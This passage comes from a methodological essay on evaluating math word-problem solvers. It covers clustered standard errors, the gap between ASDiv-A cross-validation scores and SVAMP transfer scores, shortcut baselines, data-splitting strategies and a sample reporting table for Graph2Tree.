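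The formula needs the result on every problem, which Patel and colleagues don't report. If every seed has m variations and r is the average correlation between results on the same seed, it simplifies to approximately

SE(clustered) = SE × √(1 + (m − 1) × r).

With m = 10 and r = 0.3, the standard error nearly doubles to 3.0 points, and the interval becomes 43.8 ± 5.9. The table shows how much the interval's width depends on r.

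| Correlation within a seed | 95% interval for 43.8% | Independent problems that would be as informative |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ± 3.1 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | ± 4.2 | 526 |
| 0.3 | ± 5.9 | 270 |
| 1 | ± 9.7 | 100 |

The value of 0.3 is an assumption, but a measurement on a similar test supports it. Miller calculated simple and clustered standard errors for Anthropic's models on MGSM, which has 250 grade-school math problems, each in ten languages. The clustered error was 1.88 times the simple one, which implies a correlation of about 0.28.

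However, a translation keeps the answer, while many SVAMP variations change it. Suppose half the variations of every seed need subtraction and half need addition. A solver that always subtracts would get exactly half of each seed's variations right, so the choice of seeds would hardly affect its score. Its results within a seed would be negatively correlated, and even ± 3.1 would be too wide. This is a good reason for researchers to publish the result on each problem, with its seed.

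The cross-validation score also has sampling error. If the 1,218 problems in ASDiv-A are treated as independent, the score of 82.2% has a standard error of 1.1 points. That is probably too small, because each problem is used for both training and testing, so the results of different folds are not independent. In a simulation by Bates and colleagues with 90 observations, confidence intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time. The intervals had to be about 1.6 times as wide to bring the miss rate down to 10%.

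For a gap between tests with different problems, we can combine the two errors:

SE(gap) = √(1.1² + 3.0²) ≈ 3.2 points.

The gap is then 38.4 ± 6.3 points. Widening the error on ASDiv-A by a factor of 1.6 would raise the gap's error only to about ± 6.8 points, since most of the uncertainty comes from SVAMP. Either way, the gap is far too large to be due to chance in which problems the tests contain, which is the only source of uncertainty the interval covers. It does not account for variation between training runs or for how the gap might change on a test that other people wrote differently.

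### Comparing two solvers

Graph2Tree scored 2.8 points higher than GTS on SVAMP. Both solvers faced the same problems, and they probably found many of the same ones hard. Miller therefore recommends calculating the error of the difference directly:

SE(A − B) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B),

where r is now the correlation between the two solvers' results. With r = 0.5 and no allowance for seeds, the lead is 2.8 ± 3.1 points. Ignoring the correlation would give ± 4.3. Pairing the results makes the comparison sharper without a single new problem, but this lead is still too small to rely on.

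Miller also calculates that, under typical assumptions, a test needs about 969 independent problems to detect a true difference of 3 points four times out of five. SVAMP has more problems than that, but problems from the same seed may not be independent. If differences between solvers correlate at r = 0.3 within a seed, SVAMP is equivalent to about 270 independent problems and can reliably detect only differences of about 5.7 points or more. Many reported improvements on SVAMP are smaller than that.

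Language models add another source of noise when they choose their words partly at random. *evalci* points out that two runs of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. Averaging the scores of several answers to each problem reduces this noise. In an example of Miller's, two answers per problem reduce the variance of the overall score by a third, and four reduce it by half. More answers could not reduce it by more than two thirds in that example, because the rest comes from the choice of problems. Miller advises against making the model less random just to reduce the noise, since that changes the model being tested.

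### Scores that help explain the gap

A gap says little about the solver if the new test is simply harder. Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, illustrate this with a model that scores 90 on its home domain and 75 on another. If training on the new domain would have given it 80, it lost only 5 points by training elsewhere. If training there would have given it 70, it lost nothing, even though its score fell by 15. In general,

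source drop = target drop + difference in difficulty.

The source drop is another name for the transfer gap. The target drop is the target-trained score minus the transfer score. The rest of the source drop is the home score minus the target-trained score.

Calderon and colleagues measured all of these on more than 14,000 domain shifts, across seven language tasks and 21 models. Large source drops mostly occurred when the new domain was harder. They conclude that studies based only on challenge sets and source drops make models look less robust than they are. None of their tasks was mathematical, and they deliberately left out challenge sets, so we can't infer from their results how SVAMP's gap divides. But the results are a strong reason to report a target-trained score whenever someone offers a gap as evidence of poor transfer.

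It would also help to know how training on the harder test changes the score on the original one. *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (2019) recommends training a model further on a small part of the challenge set, then testing it on both sets. If the gap closes, the original training data probably lacked variety. If the challenge score stays low, the problem is probably in the model. If the original score falls, the two sets conflict in some way, for example because a shortcut that works on one fails on the other. Patel and colleagues give no ASDiv-A score for their target-trained solver, which reached about 65% on SVAMP, so we can't tell whether it got better at understanding word problems or replaced one set of shortcuts with another.

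A target-trained score is unnecessary if the only question is how many problems on the new test a solver gets right. For example, a teacher who wants to use the solver to mark a worksheet doesn't need to know why it fails on some problems.

A report should include shortcut baselines next to any high cross-validation score. Always choosing the most common template shows what score is possible without reading the problem. A network that ignores word order, and an ordinary solver tested on problems with the questions removed, show what score is possible from only part of the problem. The network that ignores word order solved about half of ASDiv-A, so the first 50 points of any solver's score there are weak evidence of understanding. The report should give each baseline's score on both tests, because a shortcut that fails on the harder one may explain some of the gap.

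When readers use the results to choose a solver, they also need the ranking on both tests. ARIS and KAZB changed places in 2014 when the folds changed, and KNOWLEDGE moved from third on AllArith to first on Perturb. Søgaard and colleagues found a similar reversal in a program that labels words as nouns, verbs and so on. Removing its final layer lowered its score on random splits from 0.962 to 0.952, but raised it on news from another source from 0.927 to 0.930. If the error bars are too wide to separate two solvers, the ranking should mark them as tied, and the report shouldn't call a change in their order a reversal.

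### Random folds or held-out sources

Researchers in other areas of language processing have argued about whether random splits should be the norm. In 2019, Kyle Gorman and Steven Bedrick showed that rankings of word-labeling programs changed when they replaced a corpus's standard split with random ones. They recommended random splits so that nobody would build systems to suit one test set.

Søgaard and colleagues replied that random splits are too optimistic. They compared scores from several ways of splitting a corpus with scores on new samples of the same kind of text, such as headlines from the following year. In one of seven tasks, detecting whether two neighboring words had been swapped, the model removed 81% of the baseline's error on random splits but 45% on text from a different collection of books. Testing only on the longest sentences, or on a cluster of sentences unlike the training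 data, usually gave better estimates, but scores on the deliberately dissimilar test sets were still too optimistic in four of the seven tasks. Søgaard and colleagues therefore recommend using several independent test sets, and biased splits like these only when independent sets are unavailable.

*The Effect of Data Partitioning Strategy on Model Generalizability* (Liu and Dorr, 2024) defends random splits with experiments on dividing words into meaningful parts, such as "avocado" and "s". For each of 19 languages, Liu and Dorr set aside part of the data as a new test, then split the rest both at random and in ways designed to be difficult. When they drew the new test at random, random splits predicted the scores on it almost exactly, while difficult splits gave predictions that were too low. When they made the new test as different as possible from the rest of the data, both gave predictions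 that were too high, by an average of 0.15 for random splits and 0.09 for difficult ones, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The first of these results is close to inevitable, because random parts of the same corpus resemble each other. But that doesn't show how a solver will do on a new publisher's worksheets, and Liu and Dorr acknowledge that they had no data from other domains. Random splits did, however, predict the order of four models correctly slightly more often. For an ordinary new test they did so in 91.5% of cases against 90.3%, and for a difficult one in 78.7% against 75.8%. Random splits may therefore do no harm when the aim is to pick the better of two solvers. The margins are small, though, and one model was far ahead of the others in every language, which made part of the ranking easy to predict.

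Making tests hard for their own sake is also risky. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, object to test sets of problems that some existing model got wrong. Such a set guarantees low scores, and it rewards a new model for making different mistakes, even if it makes just as many. They would instead keep training and test data from the same source and improve the data. Their objection applies to the worst-case paraphrases that Kumar and colleagues searched for in 2021, but it has less force against SVAMP and Perturb, whose creators did not select problems by a solver's mistakes.

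Software can now produce difficult splits automatically. *Splytters* (Larson and Shah, 2026) presents a library with 31 ways to split a corpus. On text classification, the hardest split lowered accuracy by 36.1 points compared with a random one, almost as much as the fall on SVAMP, and it required no new examples. When Larson and Shah separated short film-review sentences from long ones, a program could almost always tell the two sets apart, but accuracy didn't change. A measure of how different two sets look is therefore no substitute for testing a solver on them, and Larson and Shah recommend trying more than one kind of split.

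When whole sources of word problems are held out, as in the 2014 comparison of ARIS and KAZB, both kinds of fold test the same problems, so harder problems can't explain a difference between the two averages. Neither a challenge set nor an automatic split has this advantage. Holding out a source also matches a real situation, in which a school buys worksheets from a new publisher. *Investigating data partitioning strategies for crosslinguistic low-resource ASR evaluation* (2022) applies the same idea to speech recognition by holding out all the recordings of one speaker. For a language with a single speaker, it holds out whole recording sessions, much as one could hold out whole worksheets from a single website.

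The method has two drawbacks. A source may contain nearly all the problems of one type, as IXL did with comparison problems, so holding it out leaves the solver with little training on that type as well as none on the source's writing style. With only three sources, the average also depends heavily on which three they are. These drawbacks don't justify going back to random folds alone. It is better to report both scores, list the problem types in each source, and show the accuracy for each source separately.

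Which score should come first depends on the claim. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, reviewed 257 papers on evaluation and concluded that the choice should follow the purpose, with "no one right answer". Random folds suit a claim about more problems from the same sources, or a comparison of two training methods on equal terms. A claim that a solver can do elementary word problems needs held-out sources, because it covers problems from any source. Readers took most of the papers that reported 80 to 90% on MAWPS and ASDiv-A to be claiming that solvers could do elementary word problems, but the evidence supported only a claim about more problems from the same sources.

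### A filled-in example

The table follows these recommendations for the best solver of 2021. Standard errors are in parentheses, as Miller suggests. The standard error for SVAMP assumes a correlation of 0.3 within each seed.

| What to report | Graph2Tree with RoBERTa |
|---|---|
| Training for the cross-validation score | ASDiv-A only, about 980 problems per round |
| Training for the transfer score | MAWPS and ASDiv-A together: 3,591 problems in the paper, 3,138 in the released data |
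| Test problems in the training data | No SVAMP problems, but all 100 of their seeds |
| Folds | Five random folds, balanced by problem type, with sources mixed |
| Same trained solvers for both scores | No |
| Cross-validation score, ASDiv-A | 82.2% (1.1), 1,218 problems |
| Transfer score, SVAMP | 43.8% (3.0), 1,000 problems from 100 seeds |
| Transfer gap | 38.4 points (3.2), 95% interval from 32 to 45 |
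| Target-trained score, SVAMP | About 65%, folds by seed, solver not named |
| ASDiv-A score after training on SVAMP | Not reported |
| Most common template | 21.2% on ASDiv-A, 11.7% on SVAMP |
| Network that ignores word order | 51.2% on ASDiv-A, 18.3% on SVAMP |
| Same solver with the question deleted | 64.4% on ASDiv-A, 30.8% on SVAMP |
| Rank among Seq2Seq, GTS and Graph2Tree | First on both tests, but too close to GTS to separate them |
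| Score with whole sources held out | Not reported |
| Variation between training runs | Not reported |
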